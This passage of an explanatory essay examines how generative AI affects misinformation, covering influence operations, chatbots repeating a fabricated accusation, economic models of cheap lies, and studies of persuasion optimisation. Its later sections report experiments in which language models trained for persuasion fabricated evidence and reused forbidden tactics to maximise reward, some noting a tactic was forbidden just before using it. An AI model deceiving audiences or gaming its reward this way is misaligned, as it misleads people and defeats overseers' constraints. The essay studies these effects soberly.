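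In the sessions where disaster was coming, between 72 and 95 per cent of the opening signals were "Safe", depending on group size. In a separate condition without communication, 57 per cent of uninformed players stayed put. Krishna and colleagues used that figure to set the model's bias, so that a reassuring message counts 1.3 times as much as a warning. A person with equal numbers of reassuring and warning neighbours then accepts the reassurance about 57 per cent of the time.

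Reassurance did well both in the half of the sessions where disaster was coming and in the half where the reassurance was true. The players' preference for comfort therefore helped the truth only when no disaster was coming. This seems to conflict with the evidence that people prefer to pass on threats. The results probably differ because heeding a warning in the game cost a player half of their money, whereas people can retell a frightening story without giving anything up. Alarming claims may therefore spread best when nobody has to act on them.

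The model's curves were statistically indistinguishable from the players' behaviour in most conditions. This is limited support for the model, because the larger groups had only three or four sessions of each type, too few to reveal moderate differences, and because Krishna and colleagues took the bias and the opening signals from the experiment itself. A second experiment, in which 626 people played four rounds, was a somewhat harder test, because the researchers tuned the effect of past experience on one round of one scenario and then predicted the rest.

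The model also includes the "spiral of silence", a theory that people who think they are in the minority stop speaking, which makes their view look rarer still. Krishna and colleagues simulated a disaster in networks of 1,000 people, starting with equal numbers spreading the true warning and the false reassurance. They varied only how willing the people with the warning were to speak against the majority:

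| People who start with the true warning | Correctly informed at the end, sparse network | Correctly informed at the end, dense network |
|---|---|---|
| Most reluctant to speak | 31% | 24% |
| Chosen at random | 43% | 38% |
| Most outspoken | 51% | 53% |

A few outsiders who always speak up, such as health officials, could also change the result. Bringing the informed share to at least half took outsiders equal to about 2 per cent of the population in sparse networks and 5 per cent in dense ones. The researchers present this as a way to help the truth, but bots never censor themselves either, so a small number of fake accounts could discourage real people from contradicting them in the same way. Those people's silence would then make the fake accounts' view look like the majority view.

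### Counterfeit prestige and the Talarico video

Faking a respected voice is an old tactic. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, Russia used an invented writer to place articles on real news sites in 2016, recruited unwitting freelance journalists in 2020 and paid popular American commentators in 2024. Generative AI makes some of this easier. In October 2026, Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote* described videos in which AI-made copies of famous people urged Americans not to vote for Democrats. US intelligence attributed the videos to Russia.

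Another operation targeted Talarico that month. On 20 October, the day after early voting began in Texas, a new X account with few followers posted two videos falsely accusing him of misconduct. In one, a man speaking to the camera said he was a former student of Talarico's. Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Man Claiming to Be Ex-Student of Democratic Senate Nominee* (2026), a fact check published the next day, reports that the man whose name the video used said he was not the person in it. Researchers attributed the videos to Storm-1516, a Russian group known for staging false testimony by supposed whistleblowers. The group often films actors and uses AI to swap their faces.

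NPR's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026) traces how the videos spread. Fifteen accounts that a researcher identified as bots shared the post at once. About twelve hours later, three accounts with large followings posted one of the videos themselves, and other accounts pushed those posts into replies to politicians and journalists. That video had about 857,000 views within 24 hours. By late the next day, X had suspended the original account and one of the large accounts, and the other two large accounts had deleted their posts. Copies were still online a week after the first post, some with hundreds of shares, according to 95.5 WSB's *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026).

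Fifteen bots can't make a claim look popular across a country. They may have helped the post spread at first, but the operation seems to have depended more on the prestige of a witness who claimed to know the candidate, and then of three accounts that large audiences already trusted. The videos also used a real person's identity, which made the witness easier to believe but gave fact-checkers someone to ask.

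Chatbots then gave the claim another kind of authority. Almost a day after the video appeared, NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods, asked several of them whether anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the false claim. So did the AI summary above Google's search results, which cited pages that did not mention the subject. Readers can inspect the account behind a post on X and distrust it, but a chatbot presents the claim as its own answer, which users may trust because the chatbot has been right about other things.

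The chatbots probably failed because of a data void, a subject with little reliable information available yet. Honest news organisations need time to check an accusation, so for the first few hours nearly everything online about it may come from the people who invented it. It isn't clear that Storm-1516 was aiming at chatbots.

The problem predates this election. In a 2024 audit, NewsGuard found chatbots repeating a story that an Egyptian investigative journalist had been killed to hide a villa purchase by the Ukrainian president's family. Egyptian officials had no record of such a journalist, and several chatbots cited a website that reporters had already exposed as part of a Russian operation. The company's January 2026 audit, listed among NewsGuard's *Reports*, found that 11 leading AI tools repeated false claims about the news more than 28 per cent of the time. NewsGuard deliberately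 asked about falsehoods in circulation, so the figure doesn't measure how often ordinary answers are false.

### Whether any of this changed beliefs

Good evidence shows that these operations reach people, but very little shows that they change minds. CBS News' *James Talarico wins Texas 2026 Senate election, flipping seat for Democrats* (2026) reported that Talarico won the election. His win rules out a decisive effect but not a smaller one, because nobody knows how many votes he would have received without the video. The count of 857,000 views doesn't show how many viewers lived in Texas, watched to the end or believed what they saw.

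After the midterms, CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* (2026) also found little sign that foreign operations had changed the results. Javaid's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about the campaigns' own AI ads. These are journalists' assessments of a whole election, and they could easily miss an effect of a few thousand votes in one state.

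The best direct measurement concerns an older network, which people at Russia's Internet Research Agency ran by hand. Gregory Eady and colleagues (2023) linked Americans' survey answers during the 2016 election to the posts in their Twitter feeds. They found no meaningful relationship between seeing the agency's posts and changes in attitudes or voting. One per cent of users accounted for 70 per cent of the exposure, which was concentrated among strong Republicans, many of whom presumably needed no persuading. A network of AI personas might reach a wider public and argue better, so this result gives reason to doubt large effects but doesn't prove that new networks will fail too.

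Changing beliefs may not be the main aim. Darren Linvill, who studies propaganda at Clemson University, told NPR that "it is hard to persuade anybody of anything, ever," but that it is possible to reinforce what people already believe. Lisa Kaplan, whose company Alethea tracked the Talarico video, thinks such posts in the last days of a campaign are meant to stir up anger or fear and so affect who votes. Surveying voters only on whether they believed the accusation would miss that effect.

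## When false claims become cheaper to produce

The selection equation treated the inflow of new false claims as fixed, but people decide how many to make, based partly on whether the audience will be worth the cost. *The impact of AI and digital platforms on the information ecosystem* (Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet, 2025) presents an economic model of this decision. In the model, if lies become cheap enough, they make up most of what publishers produce, even when most readers can spot them. They make up a much smaller share of what people read.

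### Two kinds of reader

The model has many small publishers that can produce true news, false news or both. They earn advertising money in proportion to the time readers spend with them. A false item costs θ times as much to produce as a true one, where θ is between 0 and 1. Some publishers lie for political reasons, and the model counts the political benefit as income.

A share ω of readers can tell true news from false perfectly and without effort, and they ignore the false news. The other readers can't tell the difference at all. Everyone reads for longer when there is more news they accept, but reading time grows more slowly than the amount of news. It is proportional to that amount raised to the power σ, a number between 0 and 1. If σ is 0.5, for example, four times as much news only doubles reading time.

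Suppose that all news is true at first and that both kinds of reader value news equally. A publisher who adds a lie pays only θ of the usual cost but reaches only the share 1 − ω of readers who can't recognise it. Lying is therefore unprofitable if 1 − ω is no larger than θ, or in other words if

ω ≥ 1 − θ

In what Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet call a truthful equilibrium, all publishers tell the truth because none could earn more by lying. If a lie costs a fifth as much to produce as a true story, this equilibrium requires at least four-fifths of readers to be able to recognise lies.

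If too few readers can, publishers add lies until another lie earns as much per dollar spent as another true story. Let T and L be the amounts of new true and false news. An extra true item earns money in proportion to ω·T^(σ−1) + (1 − ω)·(T + L)^(σ−1), where the first part comes from discerning readers and the second from everyone else. An extra lie earns only the second part. Since it costs θ times as much, the two are equally profitable when the second part equals θ times the whole sum. Solving for the share of lies in new output, P = L/(T + L), gives

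P = 1 − [ω/(1 − ω) · θ/(1 − θ)]^(1/(1−σ))

In this truth-lies equilibrium, some true news survives because discerning readers spend more time on each true story when there are fewer of them. This extra attention eventually makes true stories worth their higher production cost.

### More lies produced than read

The table shows what happens as lies get cheaper when 80 per cent of readers are discerning and σ is 0.5.

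| Cost of a lie relative to a true story (θ) | Lies as a share of new output | Lies as a share of reading time | Amount of true news, compared with the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.15 | 50% | 13% | 88% |
| 0.10 | 80% | 29% | 75% |
| 0.05 | 96% | 52% | 58% |

In the model, halving the cost of a lie from 0.2 to 0.1 raises lies from none of the output to about 80 per cent, but to only 29 per cent of reading time. Discerning readers, who are four-fifths of the audience, spend no time on lies. The other fifth can't tell lies from real news, so they see about five times as much news that looks genuine, and each reads for 2.25 times as long as a discerning reader. They account for 36 per cent of all reading time and spend 80 per cent of it on lies, which comes to 29 per cent of the total. In general, lies' share of reading time is (1 − ω)P / [ω(1 − P)^σ + 1 − ω], where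 P is lies' share of output, ω is the share of readers who are discerning, and σ sets how strongly reading time rises with the amount of news that looks genuine.

True news declines as well, partly because lies take up the time of readers who can't recognise them. Producing lies also uses some of the publishers' capacity, so each additional true story costs more to produce. The last column assumes that costs rise with output as steeply as in the paper's charts, and leaves out slower effects on the total stock of information.

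The results depend heavily on σ. If reading time did not respond to supply, lies that cost a tenth as much to produce as truths would make up 56 per cent of output but 11 per cent of reading time. A fixed amount of attention would therefore limit the damage but not prevent it.

### When true news gets cheaper too

AI also reduces the cost of producing true news. If it cut the costs of true and false items by the same proportion, there would be more of both, but θ and the share of lies would stay the same. The proportions may differ, though, because AI can write an article more easily than it can find out what happened.

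Suppose a true article costs $800 to report and $200 to write, while a false one costs only the $200 to write. The ratio of the false article's cost to the true one's, θ, is then 0.2. If AI cuts the cost of writing to $20, both publishers save $180 per article, but θ falls to about 0.024. With the same readers as before, false articles rise from none of the output to 99 per cent. They still make up 96 per cent if AI also halves the cost of reporting, and they stay at zero only if the cost of reporting falls by 90 per cent, as the cost of writing did.

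AI will reduce the cost of reporting more for some subjects than for others. It can cheaply search thousands of court records or translate foreign newspapers, and in mathematics a computer can check a proof. But someone still has to persuade a frightened witness to talk, or go to a town to see whether a bridge has collapsed. For claims like these, which depend on new observations, the cost of producing a false report probably falls most relative to the cost of producing a true one.

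AI may also change the share of readers who can recognise lies (ω). In the example where a lie costs a tenth as much as a true story, raising ω from 0.8 to 0.9 would eliminate lies. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet expect AI to do more to disguise lies than to expose them, mainly because people don't constantly check what they read, but they acknowledge that the question is open.

### Lost revenue for people who gather facts

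AI could reduce the supply of true news even if nobody lied. A chatbot can answer a question using facts that a newspaper paid to discover, so the reader may have no reason to visit the newspaper. In the model, intermediaries like this take a share λ of the time people spend looking for information, and publishers earn money only from the remaining 1 − λ. When λ rises, publishers produce less.

This can have lasting effects because news goes out of date and publishers have to keep replacing it. Existing knowledge also makes new facts cheaper to find, so if the stock of information falls too far, it may never recover. With the numbers Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet chose to illustrate the mechanism, raising λ from 20 to 40 per cent lowers the long-run stock of true information by about a fifth, and raising it above about 50 per cent causes the stock to fall to zero. Because the numbers are illustrative,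 the 50 per cent threshold is not an estimate for any real market.

The argument extends a paradox that Stiglitz and Sanford Grossman described in 1980. If market prices already reflected all available information, nobody would pay to collect it (Gioino, 2026, *Nobel laureate Joseph Stiglitz warns AI's hunger for internet comments could degrade*). Similarly, if a chatbot were perfectly reliable, readers would have no reason to visit its sources. Chatbots' mistakes now give people some reason to check the original, so making chatbots more accurate could weaken the incentive to gather facts.

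But AI can make reporting cheaper and help people use existing information. Some AI companies also pay publishers. OpenAI, for example, has a deal with News Corp, which owns the *Wall Street Journal*. Intermediaries may also send readers to outlets they would not otherwise have found.

In the model, losing diverted readers hurts publishers of true and false news equally, so λ has no effect on the share of lies. In practice, the loss probably hurts publishers of true news more. A newspaper that loses its advertising has to lay off reporters, whereas a government can keep funding a propaganda site that earns nothing.

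### What the model leaves out

The most important omission is probably reputation, since a publisher in the model can lie without losing future readers. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet suggest adding reputation in future work. They also leave out network effects, such as a story gaining readers because others are sharing it.

The economist Wei Li (2025) recommends further changes in a published response, *Discussion of "The impact of AI and digital platforms"*, including replacing the two kinds of reader with a probability of detection that depends on how convincing the lie is. Readers could also decide whether to check a claim, and AI would affect both how much effort checking takes and the risk of getting a wrong answer. Publishers could aim lies at the people most likely to believe them, including some who would normally count as well informed. Li adds that science may suffer less than news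 from the loss of readers, because grants, subscriptions and patents help pay for it.

Li's most serious criticism is that nobody has fitted the model to data, which leaves readers "unsure how large the effects might be". A rough comparison suggests that the model exaggerates them. The studies from 2019 to 2021 that Acerbi cited put misinformation at no more than about 5 per cent of the information circulating on social media. In the model, with 80 per cent of readers discerning and σ at 0.5, lies take up 5 per cent of reading time only if each costs about 18 per cent as much to produce as a true story. But people could invent a story in minutes long before generative AI, so lies probably cost much less than that. Either far more than 80 per cent of readers could recognise lies, or something missing from the model, such as reputation or the difficulty of reaching an audience, limited the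 spread of lies.

### A propaganda site that adopted AI

The best evidence of what AI does for a real propagandist comes from DC Weekly, a fake American news site with invented journalists. In December 2023, the BBC and researchers at Clemson University revealed that it belonged to a Russian influence operation. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) studied the 22,889 articles the site published between April and November 2023.

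Until 20 September, the site copied articles almost word for word, mostly from RT, a Russian state broadcaster, and The Gateway Pundit, a highly partisan American site. Its operators then began using an OpenAI model to rewrite articles from other outlets. They sometimes forgot to delete the model's notes, which revealed the instructions they had given it. In one note, the model wrote that the article took a cynical tone towards the US government and NATO, and in another that the article favoured Republicans and Donald Trump. The operators also had the model score articles for importance, presumably to help choose which to publish.

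After the switch to AI, DC Weekly published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in its busier period before AI. Wack and colleagues chose that period because output had dropped sharply in the two months before the switch, and including those months would have exaggerated the increase. They could not see the site's costs or rule out other changes, such as extra staff. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* reports that Russia's Internet Research Agency had a team of 400 people in 2016 and published almost 1,000 items a week at its peak. DC Weekly, a single site, averaged about 650 articles a week over the eight months, although it copied or rewrote most of them.

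The content also became broader. The operators no longer needed sources that already had the right slant, because the model could add it to a mainstream article or translate a Russian one. Wack and colleagues also found that the average entropy of an article, a measure of how varied its topics are, rose from 0.29 to 0.45. This shows that a typical article mixed more topics, but not necessarily that the site as a whole covered more, so the wider choice of sources is better evidence of breadth.

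The researchers chose ten articles about the war in Ukraine from before the switch and ten from after it, and showed them to 880 Americans. Both sets made readers more likely to agree with an article's main claim. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers found the site equally credible in both periods. The AI versions were about as persuasive as articles people had written for partisan outlets, and the operators could produce more of them.

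The lower cost of producing false claims explains little of this increase, because copying an article already cost almost nothing. AI mainly lowered the cost of looking like a real newspaper. Most of the articles served to make just over a dozen invented stories look credible, including one that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of social media users and members of the US Congress repeated that story. Counting articles therefore overstates the growth in false claims, and it doesn't measure how much looking credible helps the few false stories.

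### How much online text is machine-made

Several teams have estimated what share of web content people now produce with AI. These estimates count accurate pages, such as a plumber's chatbot-written description of services, as well as false ones.

The most thorough estimate of how common AI text is on the web comes from Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, combined two AI detectors and corrected for their errors. By August 2026, about 24 per cent of pages contained text that AI had written or edited. The share had grown by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

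*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) gives a smaller estimate, 10 per cent of English-language pages in July 2026, compared with the 33 per cent that Visokay and colleagues found for pages only in English. Both teams used Common Crawl and shared a detector, so most of the gap must come from their methods. Visokay and colleagues corrected for AI text that the detectors missed and excluded very short pages, while Bestvater and colleagues counted only the pages that a single detector flagged.

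New pages contain more AI text than old ones. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) estimated in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* that AI had written or helped to write about 35 per cent of new websites by mid-2025. In a Pew Research Center study, Bestvater and colleagues found a similar share among pages published since ChatGPT's release, but only 10 to 15 per cent of pages had a usable date.

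Dolezal and colleagues also tested whether the web had become less accurate. They used a language model to extract factual claims from web pages, and 50 people looked for evidence for and against each claim. Months with more AI text did not have significantly more false claims, and the correlation was slightly negative (−0.19). Most American adults in the team's survey believed the opposite. But each checker covered only five articles, so the test included at most 250 articles over nearly three years, or seven or eight a month. It also compared months rather than comparing AI pages with human ones. The result is reasonable evidence against a huge rise in errors, but the test could easily have missed a moderate one.

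AI text is most common where few readers are likely to see it. Visokay and colleagues ranked sites by how many other well-linked sites link to them. AI text appeared on 27.5 per cent of pages on the least-linked sites, which mostly belong to small businesses, local organisations and individuals, and on 11.6 per cent of pages on the best-linked sites. It appeared on about 6 per cent of pages on government and university sites. Visokay and colleagues also cite an audit of 186,000 American newspaper articles from summer 2025, which found AI use in about 9 per cent, mostly in small local papers.

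### Whether supply is the limit

In *Misinformation reloaded?*, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argue that demand limits how much misinformation people consume far more than supply does. False stories were already abundant and free before generative AI, yet most people in rich democracies consumed very few of them. A small group of very active users, often strong partisans or people who distrust institutions, consumed most of the rest. These users could already find stories that suited them, so producing more should change little. People's attention is also limited, and reaching them remains harder than producing content.

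Simon, Altay and Mercier also point out that AI can improve reliable news. Because reliable news is so much more common, they calculate that AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable news to "tip the scales". This is a very high threshold, because false news could do serious damage long before it overtook true news. If false news starts at 2 per cent of what people read and becomes three times as appealing, its share rises to about 6 per cent, which could matter a great deal in a close election or an epidemic.

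Elections since 2023 have mostly supported their scepticism. *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) concludes that the large effects many people predicted for the 2024 elections did not happen. It cites an experiment that showed 1.7 million persuadable American voters an average of 754 political adverts each over eight months, with minimal effects, as evidence that reaching people does not necessarily persuade them. The 2026 midterms led to similar conclusions, as described earlier.

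There are also signs that a shortage of readers discourages production. *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, an analysis from the marketing firm Graphite, found that the AI share of new articles stayed near 50 per cent for the five quarters up to early 2026. Graphite suggests that publishers noticed AI articles doing badly in search results. But some publishers expect to find readers. In March 2026, NewsGuard counted 3,006 "content farms", sites that publish large amounts of AI text to earn advertising money or spread propaganda. The number had more than doubled in a year and was growing by 300 to 500 sites a month.

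Evidence about images and videos gives less support to the argument that supply hardly matters. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) examines about 150,000 posts on X whose images or videos users had marked as misleading in attached notes. AI-made fakes increased after companies released better tools, such as the video generators Sora 2 and Veo 3.1. They also attracted a disproportionate share of attention. Among the 1 per cent of posts with the most likes, replies and reposts each month, AI images were on average 1.56 times as common as they were among all misleading images, and AI videos were 1.25 times as common as they were among all misleading videos.

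Real pictures with false captions were still far more common than AI-made ones, at 60 per cent of the misleading images compared with 16 per cent. Reusing an old photograph is easier than generating a new one. The study can't show whether AI increased the total attention that misinformation received, because the fakes may have taken views from miscaptioned photographs. It included only posts that someone had annotated, so it missed any fakes that fooled everyone.

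The argument about demand is weakest when people want information and nobody has supplied a true answer. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023) points out that people rarely want to be misinformed, but they do want cheap, useful information. In a data void like the one around the Talarico video, a few cheap articles can supply most of the available answers. The same could happen in a town whose newspaper has closed. A resident who looks up a school board candidate may find only what the candidate's opponents have generated.

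## Accuracy when messages are selected for effect

When messages are cheap to generate, a sender can also write many versions, test them and keep whichever gets the most approval or clicks, or changes beliefs the most. In principle, this favours senders who are willing to lie, because they have more versions to choose from. In recent experiments, models usually became less accurate when researchers trained or instructed them to persuade. It is less clear whether the false statements made the messages more persuasive.

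### What extra drafts buy

Suppose a flood has destroyed forty houses and killed nobody. A charity raising money can publish any appeal that fits those facts. A fraudster can use all the same appeals, plus others that mention a drowned child. If T is the set of accurate messages, M is the set of all possible messages and a(m) is the appeal of message m, then

max a(m) over T ≤ max a(m) over M

because every message in T is also in M. The fraudster's best message therefore works at least as well as the charity's. The two work equally well if the most appealing message happens to be true. That is more likely when donors follow the news and stop giving to anyone who invents a death.

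The inequality gives no idea of the size of the gap, which depends partly on how many drafts each side writes. If the appeal of drafts follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), the best of n drafts lies on average about

(0.2069·ln(ln n) + 0.942)^4

standard deviations above the mean, according to Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*. This comes to 1.5 standard deviations for 10 drafts, 2.5 for 100 and 3.2 for 1,000. Returns diminish quickly, and even a million drafts reach only 4.9.

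Honest senders also benefit from producing more drafts. Suppose accurate and inaccurate drafts are equally appealing on average, but only one draft in ten is accurate. With 100 drafts each, an honest sender can choose the best of about 10 and a dishonest one the best of 100, a gap of about one standard deviation in appeal. With 1,000 drafts each, the gap narrows to about 0.7, so cheap drafting helps the honest sender catch up if they can afford to check all the drafts.

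Writing more drafts and choosing the most appealing widens the gap between liars and honest writers if invention makes the liars' messages more varied. If a liar's drafts have the same average appeal as an honest writer's but a standard deviation 20 per cent larger, the liar's best draft leads by 0.3 standard deviations when each writes 10 drafts and by 0.65 when each writes 1,000. Giving both sides the same software would not remove the honest writer's disadvantage.

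Selection can also favour falsehoods that nobody intended. Suppose one draft in ten contains an error, and errors make drafts more appealing by d standard deviations on average. If a draft is x standard deviations more appealing than the average accurate one, its odds of containing an error are e^(dx − d²/2) times the original odds of 1 to 9. If d is 0.5, the chance of an error is 25 per cent for a draft about as good as the typical best of 100, and 33 per cent for one as good as the typical best of 1,000. But if errors make drafts less appealing by the same amount, the chance for the best of 100 falls to about 3 per cent, and selection improves accuracy. Only experiments can show which case is closer to reality.

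### Training on an audience's approval

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, to compete in three simulated markets. For each task, the model wrote two versions of a sales pitch based on an Amazon product description, a campaign statement based on a congressional candidate's biography, or a social media post based on a news article. Its instructions were to stay faithful to the source.

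Twenty simulated people compared the two versions, wrote down their thoughts and chose the version they preferred. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, played all twenty from short character sketches, some of which described film characters such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. El and Zou then trained the writing model only on the version that most of the audience preferred. In a variant called text feedback, they also trained it to predict the audience's thoughts. In each market, they used 1,024 products, candidates or articles for training and another 1,024 for testing.

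The trained models' messages usually became somewhat more popular. After text feedback, Qwen's posts won 57.5 per cent of votes against posts from the untrained version, and Llama's campaign statements won 54.9 per cent. Qwen's sales pitches barely improved, at 50.5 per cent. GPT-4o then checked the messages for five kinds of problem:

| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
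|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.91% | 1.27% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.70% | 7.23% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Populist language in campaign statements | 26.69% | 29.87% | 23.02% | 24.97% |
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.66% | 4.79% | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour in posts | 1.60% | 1.86% | 0.98% | 1.37% |

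Nine of the ten rates rose. El and Zou's summary gives relative increases, which sound much larger than the absolute ones. The "188.6% more disinformation" in Qwen's posts is a rise from about 17 posts in 1,024 to 49. Llama's 14% rise in deceptive marketing is about three extra pitches, and in two of the three runs of the check its rate was identical before and after training. Only the increase in Qwen's posts is striking, though even a small percentage could matter to a platform that carries millions of posts.

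By contrast, disinformation in Llama's posts fell by more than a quarter after training, while the posts became slightly more popular, winning 52.4 per cent of votes. Training for approval can therefore improve accuracy too. Before training, Llama's posts contained far more unsupported figures than Qwen's, which may have left more room for improvement.

The check for disinformation flagged any number or statistic that was missing from the source, such as a death toll of 80 for a bombing that had killed at least 78. It would also flag a correct figure from outside the source, and miss a false statement with no number in it. The disinformation result also depended on the audience. When El and Zou replaced the character sketches with each person's age, sex, education, income and type of area, the models again became more popular, but disinformation in campaign statements did not rise on average.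 Misrepresentation and populist language rose on average with both audiences.

El and Zou tested whether real people shared the simulated audience's taste by showing 38 participants pairs of Llama's sales pitches for 49 products. The participants preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices, or 56 per cent. This is good evidence that the training made pitches more attractive to people, although it is weaker than if 925 people had made one choice each.

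The misrepresentations probably did little to win those choices. GPT-4o flagged fewer than 3 per cent of the trained model's pitches. Even if every flagged pitch had won every vote and the others had only tied, the flagged pitches would explain about one point of the six-point lead. By the same calculation, posts with unsupported figures explain at most a third of the gain for Qwen's posts. Most of the improvement must have come from other changes, possibly including exaggerations that the check did not count.

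### Persuasion by weight of facts

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of AI persuasion, ran experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it for an average of nine minutes with a model that was trying to persuade them, and rated it again. The researchers measured persuasion by comparing these final ratings with those of a control group that had no such conversation.

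They also used GPT-4o to extract 466,769 factual claims from the conversations, and a version of the model with web search to score each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100. The scores agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample of messages (a correlation of 0.84). The researchers counted claims scoring above 50 as accurate, and 81 per cent did.

One of their methods closely resembles the drafting example. They trained a reward model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a message would change a participant's mind. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. With Meta's Llama models, this increased persuasion by 2.3 percentage points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. A small Llama model that anyone can download became at least as persuasive as the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI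 released in August 2024.

The method made commercial models only about 0.6 points more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models produce more consistent replies, which gives the reward model less to choose from. Their explanation is plausible because the gain from picking the best draft is proportional to how much the drafts vary.

The researchers also trained the Llama models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. This raised accuracy by 4.9 points but did not significantly change persuasiveness. Training on persuasive material therefore does not always reduce accuracy.

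The researchers also compared eight instructions, including telling stories and appealing to the participant's moral values. The most effective instruction, to present plenty of facts and evidence, moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the instruction simply to be as persuasive as possible. Across the eight instructions, each additional factual claim per conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

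The most persuasive models became less accurate when they followed this advice. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, up from fewer than 10, and the share that were accurate fell from 78 to 62 per cent. For GPT-4.5, the accurate share fell from 70 to 56 per cent in one experiment and from 82 to 72 per cent in another.

Ordinary product updates may involve the same trade-off. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. OpenAI has not published enough about its training to show why.

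Hackenburg and colleagues also selected the 500 conversations they expected to be most persuasive, based on the model, training and instructions used. These moved opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 on average. They averaged 22.1 claims, of which 29.7 per cent were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16 per cent in the average conversation. A participant in one of these conversations therefore received six or seven false claims instead of about one, but also about fifteen accurate claims instead of five.

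### Whether the falsehoods persuade

If false claims make these conversations persuasive, an honest sender has to give up some influence. But if they are a by-product of producing so many claims, an honest sender could remove them and keep most of the effect. Hackenburg and colleagues found some evidence for the by-product explanation. When they told one large Llama model to use fabricated information, the share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 points compared with the ordinary instruction to use facts, but the estimated persuasive effect was 0.7 points lower, a difference that could easily be chance.

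They also compared all their experimental conditions and found that, after controlling for the total number of claims, conditions with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive. A plausible explanation is that a chatbot arguing one side of a narrow question soon runs out of solid evidence and adds weaker claims, some of them wrong, while participants respond to how much evidence there seems to be.

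The fabrication test was weak, however, because its instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 points. It doesn't show what a skilful liar would achieve. Counting claims also gives each one equal weight, though a single well-chosen lie, such as a forged confession, might matter more than twenty wrong statistics.

An experiment from October 2026 suggests that making things up helps persuade an audience that has no defence against it. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) used records of 1,221 criminal trials held between 1674 and 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. One language model played the prosecutor and received a list of the evidence. Another played a juror and reported the probability of guilt after each of three speeches. The researchers trained two Qwen models as prosecutors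 by reinforcement learning, rewarding them for raising that probability.

Before training, the smaller model raised a sceptical juror's probability of guilt from 10 per cent to 59 per cent, and the larger model raised it to 47 per cent. After training, both raised it to 96 per cent. Fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. In a case about a sailor's stolen bag, the trained prosecutor cited a handwritten note that was not in evidence and "a public-house surveillance video", although the latest trials in the collection date from 1913. The models also invented more after training when they played an estate agent or a nutritionist, roles they had not been trained in.

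Wei and colleagues analysed the tactics used in 8,800 games, allowing for the strength of each case. The tactics associated with the largest changes in belief included false information, misrepresenting the evidence, telling the juror what to believe, logical argument, and anchoring (setting an early reference point for later judgements). The reward did not distinguish between honest and dishonest tactics, so training could strengthen either.

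This seems to conflict with the finding that fabrication did not help against real people. The juror's instructions probably explain much of the difference. The juror was told that the prosecutor might reveal only part of the evidence, but that whatever the prosecutor did reveal was "always true". There was also no defence lawyer to object. In terms of Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet's model, no one in this audience could recognise a lie. The participants in the British experiments could doubt what they read, and some presumably knew something about the issue.

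When Wei and colleagues asked the models whether fabricated claims were true, the models sometimes labelled them true. The inventions were therefore not always deliberate, in the sense of claims a model would label false if asked. Training made the models worse at recognising a fixed set of fabrications, even though the fabrications they produced became easier to recognise. Optimising for effect can thus produce falsehoods by making models worse at judging what is true, as well as through deceit.

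### What reduced the invention

Wei and colleagues then tried to keep the prosecutors persuasive without dishonesty. They listed 11 forbidden tactics, including false information, threats and misstating the burden of proof, and 31 permitted ones. Putting both lists in the instructions reduced the number of forbidden tactics used by 6 per cent in the smaller model and 14 per cent in the larger one. But when the researchers again rewarded only changes in belief, the forbidden tactics soon returned. The models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that a tactic was forbidden just before they used it.

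Training the models on honest speeches beforehand helped more. When a stronger model, GPT-5.4-mini, wrote those speeches, the smaller prosecutor started out using 45 per cent fewer forbidden tactics and the larger one 16 per cent fewer. This advantage also shrank during training for persuasion but did not disappear.

Changing the reward had a more lasting effect. Another model audited each game, and the researchers subtracted a penalty for every forbidden tactic it found. Apart from a small bonus for correct formatting, the reward was

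R = final belief − initial belief − 0.3k

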